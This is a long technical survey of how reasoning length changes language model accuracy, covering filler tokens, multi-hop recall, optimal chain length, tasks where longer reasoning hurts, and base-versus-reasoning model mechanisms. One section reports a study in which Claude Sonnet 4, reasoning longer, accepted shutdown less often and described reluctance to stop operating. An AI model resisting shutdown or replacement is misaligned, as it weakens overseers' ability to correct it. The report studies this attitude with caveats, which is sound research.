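These theorems don't predict how a particular model will do on a particular test. They show what some setting of the weights could do, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that they did not analyse what a model can learn. A 60-layer model that used six layers for each round could in principle track 1,024 swaps without writing anything. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰, yet models that answer directly almost never get it right.

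### Mathematics without written steps

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, published in December 2025, Greenblatt tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Each model saw ten example problems with their answers and then had to reply with only a number. Stating the problem five times in the prompt often helped, and so did adding filler text.

| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated five times |
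|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.7% |

With up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems, about twice as many as when it answered immediately. One problem it could answer immediately asks how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer, 105, is a familiar number in counting problems, so the model may have remembered it. When answering immediately, it failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

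Filler tokens raised Opus 4.5's score to 51.0%. When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, the score was 45.8%, so the gain came from the tokens and not from the instructions. This gain was only about an eighth of the gain from real reasoning, a much smaller share than in factual recall.

Memorised answers are the main threat to a test like this. Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% without reasoning on older problem sets, including past AIME papers, and did no worse on hard problems than on easy ones. Greenblatt concluded that these sets were badly contaminated and built the new one from easier or more obscure competitions, where accuracy did fall with difficulty. Any tester can check for contamination by comparing accuracy on easy and hard problems in this way. Greenblatt estimates that at least 2% of the new set's reference answers may be wrong. The set also relies heavily on arithmetic,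 so the gains from filler and repetition may not extend to other kinds of problem.

### Combining recalled facts

To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model must first recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on such questions without letting them reason first. With filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-fact questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 31%. GPT-4's best score was 9.7%. Opus 4 scored 7% on three-fact questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-fact questions. Opus 4.5 could recall 99.7% of the facts individually and answered 96.8% of the questions correctly with reasoning, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the low scores.

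Whether one lookup depends on the result of another matters more than the number of facts. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time. When it asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, accuracy fell to 7.3%. The model can look up the two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has added them. Opus 4.5 followed chains of three lookups perfectly when the prompt contained tables of the possible facts and repeated the problem, so its layers can evidently carry out three dependent lookups, and the difficulty is in doing so from memory.

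The Gemini figures need some caution because the model has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply for the model and marked any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. Marking those replies wrong could lower the score, but he also sees a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated it. The scores also depend on which facts the questions use. With better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

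A model can also get such a question right without combining facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" appear together in many texts, and the United States is a good guess anyway. They therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

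Researchers can also rule out memorised combinations by inventing the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts. Without reasoning, the models failed to combine two made-up facts but could combine a made-up fact with one they already knew. Some elicitation studies plant knowledge in a model through further training. If a task in such a study requires combining two planted facts, failing it with short reasoning is weak evidence that the model doesn't know them.

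### What reasoning adds at each effort level

In 2024, Sprague and colleagues pooled results from more than 100 papers and found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly on mathematics and symbolic tasks, with much smaller gains elsewhere. Their analysis mostly covered models that weren't trained to reason and wrote a reasoning trace because the prompt asked for one. Models trained to reason have since shown clear gains in factual recall too, although GPT-OSS-20B still gained far more on mathematics in Ma and Hewitt's tests.

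Generated tasks let testers make a problem larger without changing its rule. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described a line of people in shuffled statements, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. They used 200 lines at each length, from 4 to 1,024 people. They also made a reworded version of each problem by turning some statements round ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffling them. Each cell of the table gives GPT-5.4's result on the original version, then on the reworded one.

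| Effort | Accuracy, 4 to 1,024 people | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy, 2,048 people | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% / 82.6% | 0 / 0 | 67.0% / 67.5% | 0 / 0 |
| Low | 97.7% / 96.9% | 1,014 / 1,545 | 64.5% / 53.0% | 3,623 / 910 |
| Medium | 99.4% / 98.8% | 1,641 / 2,718 | 85.0% / 61.5% | 10,230 / 7,412 |
| High | 99.9% / 99.4% | 2,052 / 3,455 | 94.0% / 65.0% | 15,130 / 16,641 |

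Low effort added 20.6 points on the original wording, and higher effort added little more on average. The differences between effort levels appear on the longest lines, so a test using only short lines would have suggested that low effort was enough. At 1,024 people, the model at low effort gave the same answer to both versions only 78.0% of the time, while medium and high effort remained nearly perfect. At 2,048 people, low effort did no better than no reasoning, and on the reworded version it was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

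The 2,048-person problems also presented the statements differently, so their length may not be the only cause of the decline. The model did not run out of tokens. At high effort, it finished every reply to the reworded problems, averaging 16,641 tokens, but got 35% of the problems wrong.

Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that the task has a shortcut. A person at the end of the line appears in only one statement, and that statement shows which end they are at. A model can answer the question by finding that statement in a long prompt, so a line of 1,024 people need not take 1,023 steps of inference. The results therefore show how effort helps a model handle long, shuffled input, but not how many dependent steps it can take. Swap tracking tests that better, because no single statement about the ball settles where it ends up.

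The same study shows how a token budget can distort such a curve. With reasoning on and a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 100.0% of the original problems it finished, but only 87.0% of all the original problems.

### Why there can be a best length

A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never catches its mistakes, it will complete a 2,000-step chain correctly only 13.5% of the time. The benchmark *LongCoT* has 2,500 problems that take tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens, although leading models could manage each step individually. GPT-5.2 had the best score when the benchmark was released, at 9.8%. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.2.

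Using fewer steps has a cost too, because each one then has to do more. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a best length from these two effects. They treat answering as choosing among possible answers and argue that the error in a choice among m options is

error = c × m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

Here D is the number of training examples, d is roughly the number of independent input features that matter, and c is a constant. Error rises with m because each option has fewer training examples and because the options lie closer together, which makes them easier to confuse.

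Now suppose a question has N possible answers and the model reaches one of them in n steps, each a choice among m options, so that mⁿ = N. The total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step, which is proportional to

n × N^(2/(nd)) = n × e^(a/n), where a = (2/d) ln N

The slope of this curve is e^(a/n) × (1 − a/n), which is negative when n is below a and positive when n is above it. The error is therefore lowest at n = a = (2/d) ln N steps. At that length, each step has e^(d/2) options, regardless of the size of the task.

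Take a question with 4,096 possible answers, let d be 4 and set c × D^(−1/d) to 0.01:

| Steps | Options per step | Error per step | Total error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 64 | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 16 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| 6 | 4 | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| 12 | 2 | 1.4% | 17.0% |
| 24 | 1.4 on average | 1.2% | 28.5% |

The best length under the formula is 4.2 steps. Going from one step to two removes most of the error, and three to six steps work about equally well. With 24 steps, there is less than one two-way choice per step, so some of the text is redundant but can still introduce errors. For a question with only four possible answers, the error with the same numbers is 2.0% for answering at once and 2.8% for two steps, so reasoning would reduce accuracy.

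An earlier model by Wu and others, in *When More Is Less*, also predicts a best reasoning length. As Nadgir and colleagues describe it, that model balances the difficulty of single steps against the errors that build up over a sequence, but it has to assume how error grows with difficulty, whereas their own model starts from a general scaling law. They also dispute that a long trace indicates a difficult problem, since in their formula the gain from reasoning depends on N and d, not on the number of steps. Both models predict that more capable language models do best with shorter traces.

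A tester can't use the formula to set a token budget, because N is hard to count for a real question. In the paper's artificial task, every answer is true or false, and N is the number of variables the question can ask about. The formula also leaves out later steps that correct earlier ones, though much of the checking in real traces is meant to make such corrections.

Tests on language models fit the prediction loosely. Nadgir and colleagues varied reasoning length with prompts that ranged from showing only the important steps to checking every step twice. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on GSM8K and MATH-500, as did DeepSeek-V3 on most AIME problems. However, the researchers grouped the AIME problems to get the clearest signal, and the hardest group had no clear best length. They say these experiments don't prove that a best length exists.

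*Critical Thinking* (2025) also finds that accuracy peaks at a certain reasoning length, for a range of models on ten logic and state-tracking tasks. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length rose with difficulty, from GSM8K to the harder levels of MATH, even for models as small as half a billion parameters. The best single length for a test of mixed difficulty would therefore be too long for some questions and too short for others.

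### Whether content or length does the work

Prompts that ask for more checking change what the trace contains as well as how long it is. Comparing traces whose length the model chose mixes the effect of length with that of difficulty, because harder questions tend to get longer traces, as *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also suggests. But long traces are less accurate even when the question is the same. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that choosing the shortest of several traces raised accuracy on mathematics by 2.2 to 15.7 points over choosing one at random. Choosing the longest lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all its benchmarks.

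*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested whether length itself causes this. Wang and Reid sampled many traces from each of 25 models and paired short traces with ones at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan for the same question. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. The table shows how much more accurate the longer traces were on MATH-500, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

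| Models | Plans matched by a Qwen model | Plans matched by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

For most reasoning models, the large penalty for long traces almost disappears when the traces being compared follow the same plan. This suggests that long traces do badly mainly because models write them when an attempt is going wrong. The result for models without reasoning training is less certain because it depends on which judge matched the plans. On GSM8K, some of those models did better with longer traces, by as much as 7.9 points for Mistral-7B.

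Wang and Reid also had a model label the extra text without telling it which trace was correct. Restating and elaborating were equally common whether the longer trace was correct or incorrect. Checking a result was more common when the longer trace was correct, for both the DeepSeek models and the other reasoning models.

In a further experiment, the researchers padded a concise solution with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Accuracy for six models stayed close to that of the concise version, between 2.5 points lower and 4.9 points higher. Solutions of similar length that spelled out the reasoning gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padded ones. On StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, however, the wordier solutions lowered accuracy for two of the four model families.

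These findings seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' result that the length of a trace predicted accuracy better than its style did. Traces written in bullet points, bare equations or Chinese all fell on roughly the same curve of accuracy against length. But their shortest prompts probably made models leave out steps that the problem needed, while both traces in a Wang and Reid pair carry out the whole plan. Length matters until the trace includes the necessary steps, and after that the value of more text depends on whether it checks anything.

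A longer trace can help by letting the model abandon a bad plan for a better one, and matching the plans also removes this benefit. The near-zero differences therefore don't mean that a short condition will perform as well as a long one on hard problems.

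## Finding tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy or changes the answer

On most standard tests, more reasoning raises a model's accuracy or leaves it unchanged. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), Claude Opus 4 scored 90.9% without reasoning and 98.7% with it on 77 questions from the American law school admission test. Reasoning corrected six answers and made no correct answers wrong. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) finds limited evidence that reasoning lowers the accuracy of Qwen3 models, even on questions chosen to catch overthinking. To find drops in accuracy, researchers have mostly had to design tasks for that purpose.

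### Counting questions, grade predictions and logic puzzles

The board-game question that Claude Opus 4 answered with 26 comes from a set of 2,500 counting questions by Gema and colleagues. Each question names two things, adds one to five irrelevant statements containing numbers, and asks how many things there are. The answer is always 2. Another 2,500 questions use Python code as the distraction. In a prediction task, the model reads about a student's habits, such as sleep, study time and stress, and predicts a grade from 0 to 10. The last task has 200 logic puzzles, in which clues determine who or what belongs in each cell of a grid.

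The researchers tested nine models, all released in 2025, with assigned and self-chosen reasoning lengths. To assign the length, they asked for a stated number of reasoning tokens or, for OpenAI's models, used the effort setting. For self-chosen length, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The table shows how results for three of the models changed as reasoning got longer.

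| Task | Assigned length | Self-chosen length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant numbers | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was stable | Claude Opus 4 fell by a similar amount; DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors; o3 fell slightly |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved; R1 was stable | Claude Opus 4 fell less; R1 was stable; o3 was mixed |
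| Predicting grades, no examples | Errors grew, most clearly for Claude Opus 4 and R1 | Mostly noise |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4 rose, fell and recovered; o3 was mostly noise; R1 fell | All three fell, R1 the most |

The largest drop in accuracy, R1's fall from 70% to 30%, appeared only when the model chose its own reasoning length, so the long attempts may have run long because they were already failing. Claude Opus 4's smaller drops with assigned lengths are better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. However, the prompts combined the token budget with phrases such as "think harder", which may have suggested that the question was difficult.

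The Claude models tended to be misled by the distractors, while OpenAI's models mostly ignored them but misread questions that resembled famous puzzles. One such question states the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and started calculating. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate on these questions, probably because they made the puzzles harder to recognise.

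Irrelevant text alone isn't enough to make longer reasoning harmful. Gema and colleagues found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on GSM-IC, a set of school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. This may be because those problems require some calculation, whereas further reasoning is of no use once a model has counted two items.

In the grades task, study time was the best predictor of the true grade, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Including 8 or 16 other students with their grades in the prompt largely fixed this, and the error of eight of the nine models no longer changed with reasoning length. The models looked for the most similar student and used that student's grade as a guide. Without examples, they had to guess how much each factor mattered in this data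 set, so their growing errors are weak evidence that they are generally bad at prediction.

The logic puzzles show most clearly why assigned and self-chosen length need separate analysis. Solving even the largest grids without wrong turns takes only about 6,400 tokens, well within the 16,000-token budget. In the shortest traces, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried one arrangement after another and doubted deductions they had already made. When length was assigned, longer reasoning did not consistently lower accuracy across the models. The long, wandering traces may therefore be more a result of failing attempts than a cause of failure.

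No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests on the leading 2026 models, so the percentages may not apply to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Answers about being shut down

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of questions about attitudes that matter for AI safety. One set, for example, includes a question about how the model feels about being unplugged and replaced by a better assistant, with the options "I am okay with that" and "I am not okay with that". As reasoning got longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. It rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek R1.

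Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its future when it answered without reasoning, but when allowed up to 16,384 reasoning tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop operating, while questioning whether that reluctance was real.

These results show that the answers depend on reasoning length, so a tester who measures such attitudes at only one length could be misled. They don't show that the model would resist being shut down, because it only chose between two written options. There is also no answer key for the model's preferences, so the results can't show which answer is closer to the truth. The researchers singled out this set because its trend was clear. Most of the other 14 sets had flat or noisy results, and with so many comparisons, a few trends could appear by chance.

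### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. In the hardest set, HiToM, characters move an object around and leave the room one by one. The questions range in difficulty from where the object is to where character A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks it is.

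Raising o3's reasoning effort from lowest to highest lowered its HiToM accuracy from 83.8% to 69.3% but barely changed its accuracy on the other two sets. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-8B's HiToM score from 55.8% to 48.1% and raised Qwen3-32B's from 58.6% to 68.0%.

A token limit may explain much of the decline. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of English, so the cap may have cut many of them off. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. The scorer may have been counting unfinished attempts as wrong, or the later reasoning may have lowered accuracy.

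The answer format also affects whether reasoning helps. HiToM normally offers 15 options, and with them reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 8 points. When Gong and colleagues removed the options, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 51.0% to 62.9%. They conclude that the options lead a reasoning model to look for a justification for each one instead of following the story.

They also suggest that extended reasoning works badly here because theory of mind offers few intermediate steps that a model can check. HiToM is a poor fit for this explanation, because a model can check who was in the room at every move, yet this is the set where extra effort hurt o3. The other two sets rely more on reading feelings and motives, and o3's accuracy barely changed on them. However, both Qwen3 models did somewhat worse on one of those sets, ToMATO, with reasoning on, which is more consistent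 with the explanation.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, compared Claude with reasoning on and off and found almost no harm. Both modes were perfect on classic tests of false belief. On a test about nested beliefs and remembered facts, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without. On 14 altered versions of familiar puzzles, it earned 10 points with reasoning and 7 without, and reasoning never lowered its score on an item. Reasoning did cost it part of a mark on a story about sarcasm. The tests are very small, but they make it unlikely that reasoning generally damages theory of mind.

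### Implied meaning

People who hear "Some boys play" usually conclude that not all of them do, although the sentence is still logically true if every boy plays. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, asked models what they would conclude from such sentences and from sentences with "or", which usually implies "not both". Reasoning shifted 30 of 40 open-weight models towards the literal reading of at least one of the two words. Four moved the other way, and the rest showed no reliable change.

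The table shows how many percentage points reasoning added to the share of "not all" readings. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it compares the highest with the lowest amount of reasoning tested.

| Model | Yes-or-no question | Three-way choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −38.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | −5.1 |

Claude's result changes direction with the question format, so neither figure is reliable evidence of a general tendency. DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved 8.9 points away from the literal reading in the yes-or-no format, and the smaller V4-Flash moved 16.9 points away.

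In a truncation test, Qwen3-8B chose the "not all" reading 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% when forced to answer after the first 128 tokens of its trace, and only 1% by the end of the trace. In separate runs with an assigned budget, 128 tokens of reasoning also raised the share of "not all" readings, and 1,024 tokens lowered it. The sentences were the same at each budget, so the change is an effect of length. Testing only two lengths could easily miss this rise and fall.

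Both readings are valid, and the model hasn't become worse at understanding people in general. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one data set of indirect answers, such as replying "I wore gloves" when asked about leaving fingerprints. But the shift can matter in practice. If a colleague reports that some of the tests failed, a model that has reasoned at length may be more likely to consider it possible that all of them did.

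### Letters, sentiment and persuasion

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on tasks about the letters in words and random strings. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B identified palindromes with 95.2% accuracy when reasoning was off and 88.6% when it was on. Gemma4-31B did equally well in both modes on the easier tasks. DeepSeek-R1-32B seemed to gain from reasoning on several tasks, but its results can't show whether reasoning helps, because the model kept reasoning in its "non-thinking" mode, which changed only how the software recorded the trace.

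The largest reported harm from reasoning in sentiment analysis comes from a comparison between two different models. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) asked models whether film reviews were positive or negative. Without examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, while DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it was trained from, scored 97.9. With examples, both scored 99.3, so R1 was evidently able to recognise a positive review. The comparison without examples also doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of R1's extra training.

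Seven other models in the same study can run with or without reasoning. On the film reviews, without examples, reasoning changed their scores by between −0.9 and +2.1 points, and five of the seven improved. When choosing among 27 emotions, six of the seven improved with reasoning, one by as much as 16 points. Huang and Wang found traces in which a model searched a clearly positive review for small criticisms and occasionally changed its verdict. Among these seven models, such cases weren't common enough to make reasoning harmful overall on the film reviews.

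The effect of reasoning on questions about mental states depends on which mental state the question asks about. On ToMBench, one of the test sets Gong and colleagues used, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on beliefs from 65.6% to 83.3%. Its accuracy on intentions barely changed (71.5% to 72.6%), and its accuracy on questions about what someone knows fell from 55.5% to 47.9%.

Persuasion is harder to test because the right answer depends on how one person happened to react. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 discussions from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to any reply that changes their mind. The model sees the original post and two replies, and picks the reply that changed the poster's mind. In a separate task, it predicts the poster's belief, emotion and intention after reading a reply. Three people who tried small samples scored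 between 40% and 75% at picking the successful reply and between 50% and 85% at predicting beliefs. The best model slightly beat the best person at picking replies but not at predicting mental states.

Anyone comparing reasoning lengths on this benchmark should check whether reasoning makes the model favour longer replies. The successful replies were 56% longer on average, so such a preference could raise the score even if the model judged people no better. With only 200 pairs of replies, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

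### Impossible statistics that reasoning doesn't catch

Some failures persist even when the model reasons. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagree about a figure. In one case, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst reports 49% with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. With the study's sample of 2,400, the interval should be about 4 percentage points wide, not 0.06.

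Every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when asked to review such a claim on its own. In the conversation, however, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence to the analyst's claim as valid ones did. Doubts about the interval appeared in only 12% to 29% of the reasoning traces from the five models whose traces were readable. Even when they appeared, the models sided with the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious and then estimated 52–55%, close to the analyst's figure.

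Telling the models to think carefully and evaluate every source critically barely changed their estimates, which moved by −0.02 to +0.08 on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the analyst. More specific instructions to check the statistics made some models trust the impossible figures less, but those models also trusted valid figures less.

These results show that reasoning doesn't prevent the failure. A tester would have to run the same conversations with reasoning off to measure whether reasoning changes the failure at all. The models caught the error when asked about it directly, so they had the capability. The conversation didn't prompt them to use it, and a larger token budget alone may not either.

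### Whether reasoning hurts models where deliberation hurts people

People do worse at some tasks when they deliberate or explain their thinking. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, proposed that the same tasks might reveal where reasoning harms models, and tested six of them. Models got worse on three, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists:

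- judging whether new strings of letters fit a made-up grammar, after seeing examples
- recognising a face among others that match a similar description
- learning to label items when some are exceptions to the rule

The proposal succeeded on half of the tasks, so it is useful for finding candidates but is not a reliable predictor. Later evidence from garden-path sentences is also mixed. These sentences, such as "The old man the boat", lead readers to an interpretation that they then have to revise. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), people averaged 28.3% on a set of difficult sentences that included these. Reasoning often lowered models' accuracy on the garden-path sentences, but GPT-5 improved greatly when its reasoning effort rose from low to high.

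DeepSeek-R1 also writes longer traces for sentences that people find hard. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) casts doubt on the comparison with human thought, partly because R1 often writes about 1,000 tokens even for the simple control sentences.

The mismatch between people and models is clearer for implied meaning. Kou and colleagues describe experiments in which adults were less likely to take "some" to mean "not all" when they were hurried or had to remember something else, though other psychologists dispute this. If those experiments are right, extra time makes people interpret language less literally, whereas extended reasoning makes most of the tested models interpret it more literally.

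*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to tests of implicit bias, which may depend on the same kind of pattern learning as the made-up grammars. If they do, reasoning should change a model's results on them. Reasoning did reduce measured bias, but only selectively, and these experiments, too, exposed limits to the theory. According to *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), researchers still lack a principled account of which property of a task makes reasoning help or hurt.

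### Finding out why an answer changed

Four explanations cover most of the cases above, and a tester can check each by changing one thing and rerunning the short and long conditions.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction by irrelevant text | Remove the irrelevant text | The long condition recovers and the short one barely changes |
| Abandoning a good first answer | Cut the trace at several points and force an answer | The right answer appears early and later disappears |
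| A more literal reading | State which reading the question wants | The two conditions agree |
| No intermediate step to check | Add worked examples or other evidence | Accuracy stops falling as reasoning gets longer |

Several causes can act together. In the board-game question, the model was distracted and also abandoned a good first answer. Tang describes a similar pattern without distractors, in trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and extended reasoning led it to abandon that answer. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites work in which models discarded correct answers given in the prompt and kept reasoning.

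The lack of checkable steps is the least certain of the four. Worked examples did fix the problem on the grades task, and *Free Energy Heuristics* cites a study in which more reasoning made planning worse when the model had nothing to verify its plans with. But the HiToM results are evidence against it, and adding examples to a prompt can change more than the model's ability to check its work.

Before looking for any of these causes, the tester should set the reasoning length directly and count unfinished attempts separately, to confirm that length is responsible. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers on hard benchmarks used 225% more tokens than right ones, but harder questions alone could explain that difference.

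If the same model answers a question correctly with short reasoning and incorrectly with long reasoning, and the correct answer wasn't a guess, then the model still has the capability but failed to use it in the long condition. If both answers are defensible, as when "some" may or may not exclude "all", only the model's interpretation has changed. Scoring answers as right or wrong can't distinguish these cases, so the tester should also record which answer the model chose.

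## Checking which internal mechanisms the model uses

When a model solves a problem only with a long reasoning trace, it may be repeating the same internal process for more steps, or it may be using parts of the network that contribute little when it answers immediately. Every token passes through all the layers in both cases, but different components may affect the next token, and they may pass on different information. The deep-thinking ratio of Chen and colleagues measures how late a prediction settles but not which components settle it, and the factual priming that Gekhman and colleagues found doesn't show where in the network the recalled facts take effect.

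Whether the model uses the same components in the short and long conditions affects how to interpret failure in the short one. If it does, it may have failed only because it had too few steps. If it uses different components, the short condition partly tests something other than what the long condition tests.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

A base model is a model before any training to reason. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models perform like their reasoning versions without changing the base models' weights. The method has four steps:

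1. **Find the reasoning behaviours.** The reasoning model writes traces, and the researchers average its hidden states over each sentence. (A hidden state is the list of numbers that a token carries from one layer to the next.) They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to rebuild each average from a few patterns in a limited set. The sets they chose have only 5 to 15 patterns, so each pattern has to capture a broad kind of sentence. Another language model reads the best-matching sentences and describes what they do in the reasoning.
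2. **Find where the models differ.** The researchers run the base model on the reasoning model's traces and mark each position where the two would choose different next tokens.
3. **Learn a direction for each behaviour.** A direction is a list of numbers that the software adds to the base model's hidden state, here about 37% of the way up the layers. Training adjusts the directions to make the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token at the marked positions. A small extra network sets how strongly to apply them.
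4. **Combine the two models.** The base model writes a new answer while the reasoning model follows along. When they disagree about the next token, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's hidden state and picks a behaviour, and the software adds that behaviour's direction to the base model.

The researchers call the combination a hybrid model, which here means two models working together and not one model with two modes. They score it by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

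recovered share = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

On GSM8K, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, its reasoning version 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. The table gives the recovered share for all nine pairs and averages the results on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
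| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 101% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 86% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 49% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 55% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1's traces | −3% | −1% |
| R1-Distill 8B | DeepSeek-R1's traces | −3% | −2% |
| R1-Distill 14B | DeepSeek-R1's traces | 22% | 17% |
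| R1-Distill 32B | DeepSeek-R1's traces | 32% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B | Traces, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 15% |

The average is about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that their base models could already produce most of the useful behaviours, and that training mainly taught them when to use each one. The paper gives an average of 11% for models trained on another model's traces (distillation). That figure matches the published results only if it includes QwQ-32B, and the four purely distilled models average about 8%. The low share suggests that distillation taught behaviours the base model didn't have, but Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it could also mean their method failed to find the right directions.

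The 76% is an average over very different results. On the competition problems, the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning recovered only about half of the gap, so their training may have improved more than their timing.

The directions matter. In two of the four pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the behaviour at random cut this to 20–28%, and using random directions made the base model worse than it was without the method. Across all four pairs, the method changed the hidden state for only 5–12% of tokens.

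But the base model doesn't reach these scores alone. The reasoning model checks every token, flags each disagreement and selects the behaviour, so some of the hybrid's success may come from this help in locating the difficult choices. With such expert timing, the base model can do more than a tester could expect from a better prompt.

### The same attention heads with reasoning on and off

Venhoff's comparison changes the weights, so it tests the effect of training rather than reasoning length. In part of *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) avoided this problem by comparing the two modes of Qwen3-8B. They looked at attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. For each mode, they traced a circuit, the set of components and connections with the largest estimated effect on the model's output.

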